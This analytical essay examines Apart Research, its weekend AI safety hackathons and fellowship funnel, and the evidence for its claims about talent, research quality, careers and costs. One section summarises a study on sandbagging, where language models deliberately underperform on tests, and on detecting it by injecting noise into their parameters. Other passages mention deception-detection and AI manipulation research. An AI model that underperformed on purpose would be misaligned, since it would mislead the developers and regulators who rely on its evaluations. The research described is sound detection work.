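# Apart Research and the claim that anyone can contribute to AI safety research in a weekend

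## What Apart Research does and what it claims

Apart Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Esben Kran, a data scientist, founded it in 2022. It is best known for its weekend research hackathons, which it calls Sprints. Small teams, often made up of strangers, investigate a question about AI and submit a short report. Anyone can join for free, and Apart invites the teams with the most promising reports into programmes that last for months. Most of this happens online.

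Much of Apart's work is field-building, which means increasing the number or ability of people in a research field rather than doing the research. Apart reasons, roughly, that many capable people who will never quit a job or move to another country for AI safety can still spare a weekend, that a weekend is enough for a small piece of real research, and that this research shows who deserves more help. The claim that anyone can contribute to AI safety research in a weekend is shorthand for this reasoning, not a quotation from Apart, and people can mean quite different things by it.

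### History, size and leadership

Apart ran hackathons before it gave them a brand name. The *Apart Research* page on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, lists a hackathon announcement from 12 September 2022 and a set of results from 10 October. The regular series began that November as Alignment Jams, named after "alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

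All the figures for Apart Research's growth are its own. In a 2023 funding request, it counted 13 hackathons, more than 900 participants and 168 submitted projects. By the turn of the year, it counted 19 Sprints, 1,248 participants and 209 projects, and in spring 2025 it reported 42 Sprints and more than 3,500 participants. In October 2026, the totals on its *About* page were more than 50 Sprints, 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects.

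These counts do not fit together perfectly. Apart Research was already advertising 55 events in early 2026, so the "50+" later that year was either rounded down cautiously or counted differently. In November 2025 Apart Research put the number of submitted reports at 485. If it counted the same way both times, about seven in ten of its projects date from the following eleven months. This is plausible, because recent Sprints have been far larger than the early ones. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026), a judge at a September 2026 event on AI incidents, reported that it had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries.

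The participant count must also include many people who signed up or attended without submitting anything. The November 2025 figures are more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports, or over ten people per report, although Apart capped teams at six in 2022.

Kran led Apart as chief executive in its first years, with the machine learning researcher Fazl Barez as chief technology officer. Around the end of 2023, Kran was co-directing Apart with Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who has a doctorate in quantum optics and later became research director. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, who was listed as a research engineer on the 2025 staff list, is now chief executive. Kran now sits on the board, and Hoelscher-Obermaier is a research adviser.

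Apart has also become a research organisation, with a division that studies harmful manipulation by advanced AI. Its staff define the risks, build benchmarks (standard tests) and evaluate models against them. An earlier Apart paper, DarkBench, covered a related subject, the "dark patterns" by which a chatbot may steer its users against their own interests. Of the eight staff members Apart listed in October 2026, four were research scientists or evaluations engineers, one coordinated Sprints and one led the fellowships. The balance had already shifted away from hackathons by 2025. Answering questions for Apart during a fundraiser that year, Kran called it a misunderstanding that "Apart just does hackathons" and wrote that most working hours went into the lab and the support of longer projects.

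### From Sprint to Fellowship

For most of its history Apart has moved people through two or three stages, each smaller than the one before.

A Sprint lasts about 48 hours, or three days at some events, and has a set theme, which Apart often chooses with a partner organisation. The theme can be narrow. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), announced for 11 to 13 December 2026, starts from the problem that people responding to a security incident involving an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, cannot reliably tell whether a human is steering it. Teams can collect traces of real agents, simulate agents whose controller they already know, or build a method for distinguishing agents steered by a human from those acting alone. Each team picks one open question, works on it over the weekend and submits a PDF report, which judges then assess. Cash prizes total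 $8,000.

The format has changed little since 2022. Kran's invitation to the first November event, *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, promised starter code, a judging panel and prizes of up to $1,000. (Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model.) People could take part online or in London, Aarhus and Tallinn. Apart now calls such local sites hubs. According to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI safety*, by that hub's organiser, a single hackathon in 2026 had 17 hubs across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

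Apart introduced the second stage, the Studio, in late 2024 to make better use of its resources. Until then, teams had gone straight from a hackathon into a months-long programme. *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, Apart's guide for new entrants, divides the Studio into two parts. The team first spends about two weeks turning its hackathon report into a polished article. Those who want to continue then spend about four weeks writing a formal research proposal, possibly as part of a funding application. Teams largely direct themselves, though they can request feedback sessions and must submit a short progress form each week.

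Teams with the most suitable proposals could then enter the Fellowship, earlier called Apart Lab, which aims to produce a publishable paper. It lasts 12 to 24 weeks and takes at least ten hours a week, so that people can keep their jobs. According to *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart Research's undated guide to the fellowships, the organisation offers computing resources, help with conference travel and a research project manager, but no stipend by default. Senior experts play a small part, which Apart presents as an advantage because a programme that does not depend on scarce mentors can take more people. Apart also has Partnered Fellowships of around 16 weeks, in which an outside organisation sets the research question and supplies the mentors. Some recruit directly, without a Sprint.

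According to the same guide, Apart usually invites the top 5 to 20% of Sprint projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship. If people and projects drop out at similar rates, between 2 and 8% of Sprint projects reach the Fellowship.

Some of these names are no longer in use. In October 2026 Apart listed Sprints and Fellowships as its programmes, and by December it had added Grand Challenges, which it describes as research programmes on hard open problems. Neither list includes the Studio. Selected teams from the December Sprint are to "continue through the Apart Fellowship", so Apart may have merged the Studio into the Fellowship or dropped it.

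The Fellowship now exists in more than one form. *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a profile on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, describes a 2026 Apart Fellowship that is full-time, in person and six to eight weeks long, with only the mentors working remotely. Someone with a job in Nairobi could have joined the older version in the evenings, but would have to take leave and travel for this one.

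### The argument in five premises

In several funding appeals, Apart has explained its theory of change, which is its account of how its activities lead to the result it wants. It published the fullest version in November 2025. The argument in that version depends on five premises.

1. Relocation, career breaks and CV screening keep able people out of AI safety research. Apart contrasts its weekends with fellowships that require people to move or to leave their work, and an earlier appeal by Apart Research named London and Berkeley as the places to which its own fellows did not have to go. Kran added the matter of credentials in 2025, when he wrote that hackathons engage people "without CV discrimination".

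2. A well-scoped question, starter material and a deadline let a newcomer do real research in a weekend. Most of the difficulty in starting research lies in finding a question that is both open and small enough, and in setting up the tools. The organisers do much of this beforehand. The 2022 invitation went as far as to include people who do not write code.

3. The report shows ability better than credentials do. This is the rule by which Apart says it selects at every stage. "Your hackathon output is your application," as Apart Research tells prospective fellows, and it asks for no formal qualifications and no application essay.

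4. Staged support turns the best entrants into researchers. A good weekend report is some way from a published paper, and the later programmes exist to cover that distance. Apart's reasoning is that publications then serve as the professional credentials with which people get jobs in the field. It cites a number of such careers.

5. The field gains on balance. Apart claims three kinds of benefit: people who change careers, research results (including some from people who never change careers), and a service to other organisations. A partner can commission a hackathon on a topic it cares about and see which ideas and people emerge. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, obtained hundreds of test tasks in this way. The words "on balance" matter, because Apart itself has listed ways in which its work might do harm, such as publishing something dangerous or discouraging talented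 people.

The second and third premises could each be true without the other. Even if hardly any weekend report contains a finding that a specialist would use, a flawed experiment can show that its designer thinks clearly, as long as the judges know what to look for. Sprints would then be a decent way to find researchers, though a poor way to produce research. A Sprint might also produce a useful result without finding new researchers, if the team were experienced engineers who would have moved into AI safety anyway.

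The other premises matter only to the extent that the first is true. If able outsiders already had good ways into AI safety research, a new one would mostly attract people who could have used the existing ones.

### What "anyone can contribute" might mean

The claim has three possible readings. The weakest is that anyone may enter. A stronger one is that anyone's report adds to what the field knows. The third is that anyone might turn out to be worth supporting, so it is a mistake to decide beforehand who gets to try.

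Apart commits itself to open admission. Its website menu describes the Sprints as "Weekend research hackathons, open to anyone", and its sign-up forms support this. They include "No prior experience" as an answer to the question about AI safety background. The form in Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), for a November event, had required fields for a LinkedIn and a Google Scholar profile but accepted "N/A" in both. A month later, Apart had made the two fields optional.

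Apart also commits itself to the reading about people, and its whole structure serves that aim. In the profile *Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier*, its then co-director described the aim as "helping talented people try out their fit" in short Sprints and then helping the most promising further. In its November 2025 appeal, Apart says more bluntly that it designed "a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit" and would rather concentrate its resources on the most promising people and projects than take everyone through the programme. It even calls the parting of ways after a Sprint or a Studio "a feature". Apart turns away at least four projects in five after the first weekend, so it does not expect every entrant to become a researcher, but it believes that it cannot tell from a CV which ones will.

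"Anyone" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In the same appeal, Apart writes of "top talent" and says it deliberately tries to attract experienced people from science and engineering. In 2025 Kran objected to the idea that Apart is a pipeline for undergraduates, and estimated that 30 to 40% of Sprint participants were mid-career technical people. According to the fellowship guide, participants in the longer programmes had a median of 4.3 years of professional experience, and 74% were employed. So the person Apart hopes to find is less likely to be a complete beginner than, say, a physicist or security engineer who is new to AI safety and lives far from its centres.

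It is less clear what Apart claims about the value of the work produced. It has never needed the strong claim that every report adds knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with how few projects continue after the Sprint. But its appeals do go beyond a talent search. At the turn of 2023 to 2024 it described Sprints as a chance to "create original work", and in 2025 it wanted to find people of exceptional potential and "get them to contribute to AI safety immediately". At most, these phrases support the claim that some newcomers, given a good question, produce something of value to others within the weekend. They leave open how many do, and how valuable the results are.

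## Whether a newcomer's weekend report is research

A weekend report can reasonably count as research if it addresses an open question, uses a method that could have given a different answer, and includes enough detail for an outsider to check the result. Some reports meet this standard even though no journal would publish them, and an impressive demo does not always meet it. How often newcomers do so depends partly on what the organisers do before the weekend.

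### How a Sprint runs

The Agent Attribution Hackathon has not happened yet, so it can only illustrate the format. People can suggest a project idea when they sign up, and Apart Research asks each team to choose collecting, simulating or attributing as its main track.

It also suggests approaches, including one based on timing. An agent acting alone may act at regular intervals set by its software, whereas an agent under human direction tends to act after a message arrives, with a delay typical of a person. A team could simulate both kinds of agent, record when they act and check whether the timing distinguishes them. The experiment is small and could fail, and the team does not have to come up with the question.

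Each team must upload a title, a short summary and a PDF report by the end of Sunday. Code, slides and a recorded presentation are optional. Making code optional lets people who do not program take part, but it also means that a judge cannot always rerun an experiment. Winners get cash, credits on a sponsor's platform, introductions to mentors and a fast track to the Fellowship.

Kran's advice to other organisers shows how much Apart prepares. Ideally, he wrote, a participant could reach a submittable project by copying the starter code and typing two commands. He also wrote that teams often have no working code, or even an idea, on Sunday morning and still win the top prize. In such cases the experiment takes less than a day. Apart's one-day events, by contrast, had never worked very well except for brainstorming.

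The second premise, that a newcomer can do real research in a weekend, is therefore partly true by design. The result can still count as research, since doctoral students also often get their first question and code from a supervisor. But a good report is partly evidence about the people who prepared the event.

Judges then score each report from one to five on impact and innovation, execution, and presentation. According to Schipper, Apart expects them to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including writing an anonymous critique for the team. Apart defines a 3 as "solid hackathon work", the level of a competent team in a weekend, and expects at most 5 to 10% of projects to earn a 5 in any category. Because the scale is relative to what a team can do in a weekend, a specialist might learn nothing from a report that earns a 3. A 3 for execution still requires some scientific discipline,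 since a team that never acknowledges its limitations cannot get one.

### One judge's eight reports

Schipper read eight of the 234 entries at the AI Incident Response Sprint. His first-pass scores averaged 2.75 for impact, 2.38 for execution and 2.88 for presentation. He gave no 5s, and five of the eight entries scored below 3 for execution. He judged that two of the eight "stood up properly", which he called normal for a weekend event that requires no background in the subject.

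The execution score is the most informative here because Schipper based it on questions close to the definition of research above: whether a stranger could use what the team made, whether someone outside the project could check the central claim, whether the team said what its work does not show, and whether it had read the primary sources. By these criteria, most of the submissions he scored fell short even of the weekend standard.

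Schipper did not fully trust his consistency, so he wrote a script to compare his scores for the first four reports with those for the last four. His average presentation score had risen from 2.50 to 3.25, with smaller rises for impact (0.50) and execution (0.25). He concluded that his standard for clarity had slipped by three quarters of a level. But the gap amounts to three points across four reports, so the later reports may simply have been better. When he reread the first four, he decided he had been too harsh on two of them, so his final scores for those may have been a little higher.

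Schipper was one judge, and his eight reports were about 3% of the entries. Even if Apart assigned them at random, finding two sound ones would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 3 to 65%. His account is good evidence against the idea that nearly every weekend report is sound, but the sample is too small to give a useful estimate of the real proportion. Even if only a quarter of the 234 entries were sound, that would be nearly 60 reports.

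### Newcomers in Bogotá and Mexico

The Global South AI Safety Hackathon of June 2026 is more direct evidence on the first premise, that practical barriers keep able people out. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages, and Apart received 216 submissions. At the hub in Bogotá, 33 people attended, and 25 of them submitted reports in 11 teams. Most had never done AI safety research. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published in the field and nine had at most taken a course or read about it. The organiser, a political scientist, had never attended a hackathon and had started work on the event only six weeks earlier.

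The hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per person and roughly $310 per report. This is the cost of adding a hub to an existing event. It excludes the organiser's unpaid time and the prizes, judging and platform, which Apart covered centrally.

A local group, AI Safety México, ran hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara at the same event for about $35 a head, thanks to free venues. It counted 65 attendees and 19 projects, and none of the participants had done AI safety research before.

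People far from London and Berkeley, with no record in the field, will give up a weekend for a Sprint, even an election weekend in Colombia, and most of those who turn up will finish something. That is good evidence that Sprints are accessible. It is weaker evidence for the premise itself, because nobody has shown that the need to relocate or CV screening had kept these people out. Some may never have come across the field before.

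The Bogotá organiser also published a table showing how each hub's projects placed among all 216, based on Apart's internal rankings. The table below combines the other 16 hubs and adds the placings expected by chance.

| | Projects | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Other 16 hubs | 118 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Other 16 hubs, expected by chance | 118 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

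More than half of Bogotá's projects ranked in the top fifth. The other hubs combined had about as many projects in the top fifth as chance would predict, but fewer than expected at the very top.

Luck could explain some of Bogotá's lead. If every project had a one-in-five chance of reaching the top fifth, a hub with 11 projects would place six or more about 1% of the time. But there were 17 hubs, and the chance that at least one would get a result this unusual is as high as 18%. The organiser was also looking for funding, and so had a reason to write up a success, although the placements came from Apart.

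The prizes are weaker evidence than these placements, because Apart divided the six winner slots by region, while the percentiles compare every project with all the others. Colombian teams, two of them at the Bogotá hub, took three of the slots, but Apart had reserved three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Going by the hub totals, that was one slot for every 15 projects in Latin America, 26 in Asia-Pacific and 32 in Africa, so a Latin American team had about twice an African team's chance of winning before anyone read its report.

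Mentoring might be another explanation, but mentors alone evidently do not produce good placements. The Bogotá organiser believed that theirs was the only hub with expert mentors available all weekend. AI Safety México had six mentors, with speakers and judges available throughout, yet only one of its 19 projects reached the top fifth and four reached the top half, where chance would give nine or ten.

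The participants' backgrounds may matter more. The Mexican participants were mostly students or people early in their careers, and many arrived with what the organisers called an "industry MVP mindset". They expected to ship a minimum viable product, the simplest version that someone could use, and mentors had to steer them towards research. In Bogotá, at least two people had already published on AI safety. AI Safety México concluded that prior experience had mattered less than it expected, but its own rankings are, if anything, evidence against that.

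All these rankings compare entries with one another, so they cannot show whether the best report in Bogotá, or anywhere else, was good research by the standards of the field. One way to find out is to see what happens to a project when specialists get involved.

### A project that became a conference paper

At the end of June 2024, Apart and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, held a Sprint on detecting it. The event had 189 participants and 21 final entries. One winning entry, "Sandbagging Detection through Model Degradation", dealt with models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. Developers or regulators who rely on the test would underestimate what these models can do.

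The team assumed that hiding an ability is more complex than using it, and so easier to disrupt. They added increasing amounts of random noise to a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and tested the model at each level. Noise makes an ordinary model worse, but a sandbagging model should improve at first, because a little noise disrupts the hiding before it damages the ability. The team saw this initial improvement in two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3 small, which they had prompted to underperform.

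This was a real result by the definition above, since the bump might not have appeared. It was also narrow, because a model told to do badly was a convenient stand-in for one that has learned to hide its abilities, and the two might respond differently to noise.

In an early follow-up, the team extended the method to models that had learned to underperform through fine-tuning, which is additional training. At that point, noise could reveal that a model was underperforming but could not restore its full performance. The next version, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment* by Tice, Kreer and colleagues, was a workshop poster at NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It presented noise injection as a general method for any model whose parameters the tester can access.

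A year later the work reached the main conference. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2025) tested models of various sizes and designs and several ways of making them underperform. Adding noise also recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where nobody had told it to do badly. That removed the most obvious weakness of the weekend version. All five members of the weekend team are named on both papers, so this is almost certainly the same project.

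The weekend produced the core idea and its first confirmation, but most of the evidence that the idea holds in general came from almost a year and a half of further work. The author list also grew from five to ten. Not everyone on the original team was a beginner. Cameron Tice had recently graduated in biology, but Fedor Ryzhenkov was already an AI safety researcher at Palisade Research. Because this is one of Apart's best cases, it is weak evidence about the typical entry.

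### How many projects get further

In 2023, Renan Araujo raised the question of typical quality in the comments on a funding request by Apart Research. He had run one of its hackathons for Condor Camp, a programme for Brazilian university students, and was donating to the project. He liked it as a way to find talent but was "less sure" about the quality of the output. He also worried that Apart might be pushing people too hard to publish work that was not very good, though he said peer review would at least give them outside feedback. He wanted someone with more technical expertise to evaluate the results.

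Kran replied that the judges had "generally been pleasantly surprised at the quality of the work given the hackathon's duration". He pointed Araujo to the project list and to published papers, and defended publication by saying that the process gives people a deadline and leaves them with public code, a preprint and a talk.

This answers the worry about publishing better than the worry about quality. "Given the hackathon's duration" is again a standard relative to the weekend. The papers came from a few selected projects after months of additional work, so they are not evidence of the quality of the other reports. Kran did not offer the independent evaluation that Araujo had asked for. Araujo donated despite his doubt because he did not think output quality was the core of Apart's impact.

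Apart Research's own figures give some idea of how many projects go beyond the weekend report. Apart reported that a Sprint on failures in systems of several AI agents led to two NeurIPS workshop papers from 21 projects, along with two contributions to a larger review.

Newer events can lead to a presentation sooner. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) describes a January 2026 Sprint on AI manipulation with 70 projects, the best of which received invitations to present posters at a workshop in Paris the following month. But because Apart had coordinated the Sprint with the workshop's organisers, these posters are weaker evidence of quality than acceptance at a venue unconnected to the event.

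*What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) provides a base rate for how often projects from ordinary hackathons continue. It tracked projects from in-person events in spring 2018 by looking for commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. About 35% had at least one commit after the event, 17% were still active on the sixth day, and fewer than 4% were active after five months. Winning one of a small number of prizes made a team more likely to continue during the first week. Longer-term continuation depended on whether the team had diverse skills that suited the project.

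*Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (Wilson 2021) describes a larger study with a similar result. McIntosh and Hardin examined 11,889 projects from American student hackathons and found that only 7% had any activity six months later.

The 2 to 8% of Sprint projects that seem to reach Apart's Fellowship are in the same range, but the figures measure different things. In these studies, a project counted as active if it had a single commit, while a Fellowship involves months of work with support. Apart also decides how many teams to invite, so its figure partly reflects its own capacity. And a research report, unlike an app, can be useful even if nobody works on the code again. There is little data on hackathons that aim at research. *HackRep* (Halmans, Paganini and colleagues, 2026) collected 100,356 hackathon projects, of which its classifier labelled only 449 as scientific, and lists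 what happens to such projects as an open question.

### What a weekend can yield

Most of the useful reports from Sprints present pilot results, tools or negative results. The noise experiment was a pilot, which showed that an effect exists in a convenient setting and is worth studying further.

A tool can be useful even if the study around it is limited. At a 2024 Sprint on AI and democracy, one team built a program that generated fake public comments to US federal agencies, including letters on the letterhead of real organisations. The team then ran a survey with 38 responses, which suggested that people had trouble telling the fakes from authentic comments. Kran, one of the judges, thought the team could write this up and submit it as a paper.

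Negative results suit the format because a team can quickly test a hunch and drop it if it fails. At an early Sprint, one team looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Of its three candidates (counting letters, chaining premises and solving equations), one showed the pattern, and on another, performance fell and then recovered as models got larger. Such a result can save other people time if the team reports the failures as clearly as the success.

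A weekend is rarely enough time to show that a finding holds generally or to rule out other explanations. Another team at the deception Sprint collected 1,200 responses from GPT-3.5-turbo and found that deceptive answers tended to take longer. But response times also depend on the length of the answer and how busy OpenAI's servers are. Separating these causes would require more data, better controls, and probably some familiarity with how such services work.

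Lack of time and knowledge also makes it hard for teams to check their own work. For *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte interviewed participants from different teams at a two-day hackathon in central Europe. All of them tried to check AI tools' output before using it, but they often lacked the time or subject knowledge to do so properly. Organisers of scientific hackathons plan for these limits. *Hacktive Matter* (2025), by a group that ran several such events, describes ending each one by setting every participant or team a concrete goal for the next two to three months, then holding online meetings to keep the work going.

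## Whether sprints find and train researchers

Apart supports only a few teams after the weekend. Its theory is that the teams' reports show which ones are worth supporting, and that the support turns their members into researchers.

### From 5,000 participants to 30 placements

In November 2025 Apart Research counted more than 5,000 Sprint participants, 485 reports and 22 peer-reviewed papers. It also counted 45 people in the Studio since it opened, 105 fellows and 30 "placements" at more than 20 organisations. So about 2% of participants became fellows, and 0.6% found a position that Apart counts as a placement.

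Both rates probably understate the chances of someone who finishes a project, because most of the 5,000 never submitted a report. If each report had two to four authors, 970 to 1,940 people submitted one, counting anyone who submitted twice as two people. Of these, 5 to 11% became fellows and 1.5 to 3% found a placement.

The counts also seem to have different dates. Apart labelled them all as November figures, but it had already reported 105 fellows and 22 papers that spring, when it had 3,500 participants. On the spring figures, 3% of participants became fellows. The November participant total probably also includes the thousand or more people taking part in a Sprint that same weekend, who had not yet had a chance to go further.

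Other errors go the opposite way. Some fellows may have joined without a Sprint, since Apart recruits directly for some partnered projects. Apart's staff write papers too. "Placement" is also a loose term. Kran's examples in 2025 included METR, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also an organisation called AI for Animals and the co-founder of an unnamed start-up. In 2023 he mentioned people who went through the funnel and got jobs at Apart itself.

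By October 2026, Apart Research claimed more than 60 publications. It did not call them peer-reviewed, so the figure may include preprints and reports from its own research division. In November 2025, Apart had listed six new acceptances since June, five papers under review and at least four papers by alumni. Counting all of these would bring the total to about 37. The other 23 or more must come from 2026 or from a broader definition of a publication, and the broader definition probably explains much of the difference.

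### The METR cohort

The best-documented group comes from a Sprint that Apart ran in March 2024 with METR, which needed more tasks for its tests of AI agents. According to Apart Research, the 168 participants produced 230 ideas, 108 written specifications and 28 working implementations. Ten participants, all of whom had contributed to an implementation, then became fellows. That is 6%, about three times the overall rate.

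Six months later, the ten fellows were finishing five research projects. NeurIPS workshops had accepted papers from two of the projects, and the other three were still in progress. One of the accepted papers, "Rethinking CyberSecEval", criticised the tests Meta used to assess the cybersecurity risks of its Llama models. Apart says the work reached Meta's internal team directly, at a conference. Six of the fellows were moving into AI safety from careers in tech and cybersecurity, and the other four were students.

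METR also hired Sami Jawhar, a participant who was a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics. Apart says he got the job largely because of the Sprint. He later contributed to one of Apart's own research projects and presented it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

This cohort fits Apart's argument well. The organisers could see who had built something that worked, and those people were soon doing publishable research. But most of them already had technical careers, and building a test for AI agents in a weekend requires already knowing how to program. The Sprint is therefore better evidence that Apart can find such people than that it can train them. Apart also chose this cohort as its example when fundraising, so other cohorts may have done less well.

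### What a report shows about its authors

Testing Apart's third premise, that a report shows ability better than credentials do, would require checking whether judges' scores predict later research better than CVs do. Apart has published no such comparison, and its fellows' later work could not provide one, because the fellows received months of help after scoring well. The later careers of people with low scores would be more informative.

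A score may be a poor measure of an individual's ability. Teams usually write the reports, and a judge who reads only the PDF cannot tell who had the idea and who did the formatting. Scores also vary with the judge's mood and standards, as Schipper suspected when he compared his earlier and later marks. Teams now use AI tools for much of the work, so a polished report is weaker evidence of their skill than it was in 2022.

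Other organisations' choices are better evidence for the premise, because those organisations had their own reasons to choose well. METR hired someone after seeing his work. Prithvi Shahani used his project portfolio to get a position at Anthropic. According to the comments on Apart Research's funding request, one participant in the hackathon that Renan Araujo ran in Brazil in 2023 led a team that received an honorary prize, then used the project to get into another fellowship. Kran wrote in the same comments that participants consistently used their projects in applications to other programmes. But the organisations presumably looked at CVs too, so their decisions suggest that a report is a useful addition to a CV, which is less than Apart claims.

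Philip Quirke is the sort of person Apart says CV screening would miss. He was an IT professional with no experience in AI, and he has since written five papers, won $90,000 in grants and worked as a research lead at Martian, an AI company. But in an early testimonial, which Apart published without a name but is almost certainly his, he recalled making only "some (little) progress" during a tough weekend. A strict judge might have turned him away. His persistence and Apart's willingness to back him may have mattered more than the report he produced that weekend.

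### Who would have become a researcher anyway

People who give up a weekend for AI safety are already more likely than most to end up working on it. Apart then selects the most able of them, who would tend to do well with or without its help. Perhaps all 30 placements would have happened without Apart, or none, but more likely some would have. Counting more placements cannot settle this, because it doesn't measure the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme.

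Some former participants have tried to estimate how much Apart's programs affected their careers. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, credits the Fellowship with "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress". Joseph Miller, a full-time interpretability researcher, wrote that the hackathons "substantially accelerated / partly caused" his career. These statements are more useful than ordinary praise because they address what difference the programs made. Both mainly describe faster progress. Someone who enters the field two years early contributes two extra years of work, which is valuable but much less than a whole career.

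Even sincere testimonials are limited evidence, because people cannot know what they would have done without Apart, and Apart had every reason to print the most enthusiastic statements. Careers also have several causes. Nora Petrova wrote that Apart's hackathons led her to apply to LASR Labs, another research programme, where she co-wrote a paper that a NeurIPS workshop accepted. Both organisations could reasonably count her as a success, and if every programme did this, their combined total would count some researchers more than once.

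#### What participants said in surveys

Apart's surveys cover more people but have a similar problem. In 2023 it reported that participants rated themselves 9.15% more likely to have an AI safety career after a Sprint. For someone who started at 20%, that could have meant a rise to just under 22% or to about 29%. A funding request around the turn of the year gave the figure as 9.15 percentage points, which is the larger rise.

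If that rise were real, the 900 or so people who attended the first 13 hackathons would have produced about 82 additional AI safety careers. By November 2025, Apart knew of 30 placements from all its programmes, including any that would have happened anyway. The gap does not disprove the survey, because Apart had not followed everyone and some careers take longer than two years to start. But it is a good reason not to take participants' predictions literally, especially any made just after an exciting weekend.

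In late 2024, participants rated the hackathons 8.9 out of 10 on average, but rated the effect on their decision to pursue an AI safety career at 5.7. In an earlier survey, 80% said the Sprint had been worth at least twice as much to them as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Apart did not give response rates for these surveys in its appeals, and people who enjoyed an event are more likely to fill in the form.

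Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine learning professionals into AI safety, got a similarly favourable answer with a much smaller intervention. It held one-on-one calls with 311 of them, and 78% said the first call had accelerated their involvement. That may be true, but an answer that most people give after a single conversation is a poor measure of how large an effect is.

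#### What would show an effect

Apart has known since 2023 that its career data are incomplete. A donor, Yashvardhan Sharma, advised it to record the new jobs and promotions that resulted from its hackathons. Kran replied that Apart had lacked the capacity to track everyone and that what it had was "not comprehensive data at all". In November 2025 Apart still said that it had tracked little about participants at local sites, though organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had told it of several career changes. The count of placements may therefore be too low, even if Apart caused only some of them.

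The most practical test would compare teams that only just received an invitation to the next stage with teams that only just missed one. Apart already has the judges' scores needed to identify them. The two groups should be about equally able, so if the invited teams later published more or found AI safety jobs sooner, the support would be the likely reason. Researchers would need to follow both groups for two or three years, decide in advance which jobs count, and ideally have someone classify the jobs without knowing who had been in the programme. A lottery among the borderline teams would be better because it would remove any remaining difference between the groups.

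Apart may be too small to run this comparison alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the job rate from 15% to 30%, a study would need about 120 people in each group, more than all the fellows Apart had counted by 2025. Several programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would also miss any benefit to the best teams, which are far above the cut-off, and a few exceptional people could account for most of the value of a programme like this.

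Testing the Sprint itself is harder because Apart turns nobody away, so there are no rejected applicants to compare with participants. Apart could use people who signed up and never came instead, but those who came were probably more motivated to begin with.

Other programmes have the same gap. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* reports that Chris Clay collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and asked in January 2024 for someone to work out how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. The article found no sign that anyone had done so.

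A Sprint could still be useful if it changed nobody's career. METR needed to hire staff, and an employer can learn things from watching someone build a task for a weekend that it would not learn from an interview. The employer would then benefit from a cheaper and perhaps better hire, and Apart could rightly claim to find researchers but not to train them.

### What it costs

Apart's stated costs have varied between appeals, partly because it has counted different things. The late 2024 figures for fellows and papers cover direct costs only, and the other two columns come from the spring and November 2025 appeals. Some of the unit costs in the table are calculated from the totals Apart gave.

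| | Late 2024 | Spring 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Sprint | $2,000–12,000 | $16,700 | $12,500 |
| One Sprint participant | from $30 | $67 | $42 |
| One Studio place | not given | not given | $1,000 |
| One fellow | $3,303 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| One published paper | $7,266 | $25,000 | not given |

The $42 figure is calculated for 300 participants, and Apart says it could accept two or three times as many for little extra money. Unpaid work by local organisers also keeps the cost down, as it did in Bogotá.

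At the November prices, all the participants, Studio places and fellows that Apart had counted by then would have cost about $780,000, or $26,000 per placement. That is cheap if Apart caused every placement, but if it caused one in ten, each additional researcher cost $260,000. The real figures must be higher, because the $780,000 covers three years of work and Apart raised $680,000 in a single year. Some of the money it raised paid for its own research, but the prices probably also leave out a good deal of overhead.

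### The 2025 funding crisis

In spring 2025 Apart announced that it would run out of money in June. It asked for $954,800, enough for eight full-time staff for a year. This was about 40% more than it had raised in the previous twelve months, and salaries made up nearly three quarters of the budget. With $238,700 it could continue for three months, but with only $120,000 it would have to cut staff and all its programmes.

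With about three weeks left in its public appeal, Apart Research had attracted $346 on the funding platform Manifund toward a minimum of $10,000, though it was also collecting donations elsewhere. One donor, who had taken part in a hackathon, asked publicly why Apart had no reserves and whether it had hired too quickly.

Kran replied that money for specific research projects was fairly easy to get, but general support for field-building came mostly from three funders: the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Apart had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had done better than promised with the previous one, but the fund turned it down. According to Kran, the person assessing the application had rated it second among all their grants, but the fund was short of money and the request was too large. Open Philanthropy had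 made a few smaller grants and had not withdrawn any, but it did not pay for Apart's growth, for reasons Kran found "somewhat hard to decipher".

If Kran is right about the Long-Term Future Fund, its refusal is little evidence about the quality of Apart's work. Open Philanthropy's caution might be stronger evidence, but Kran could only guess at the reasons for it. Other organisations had similar trouble getting funded. Arkose closed in 2025 after applying to all the major funders it thought might be interested.

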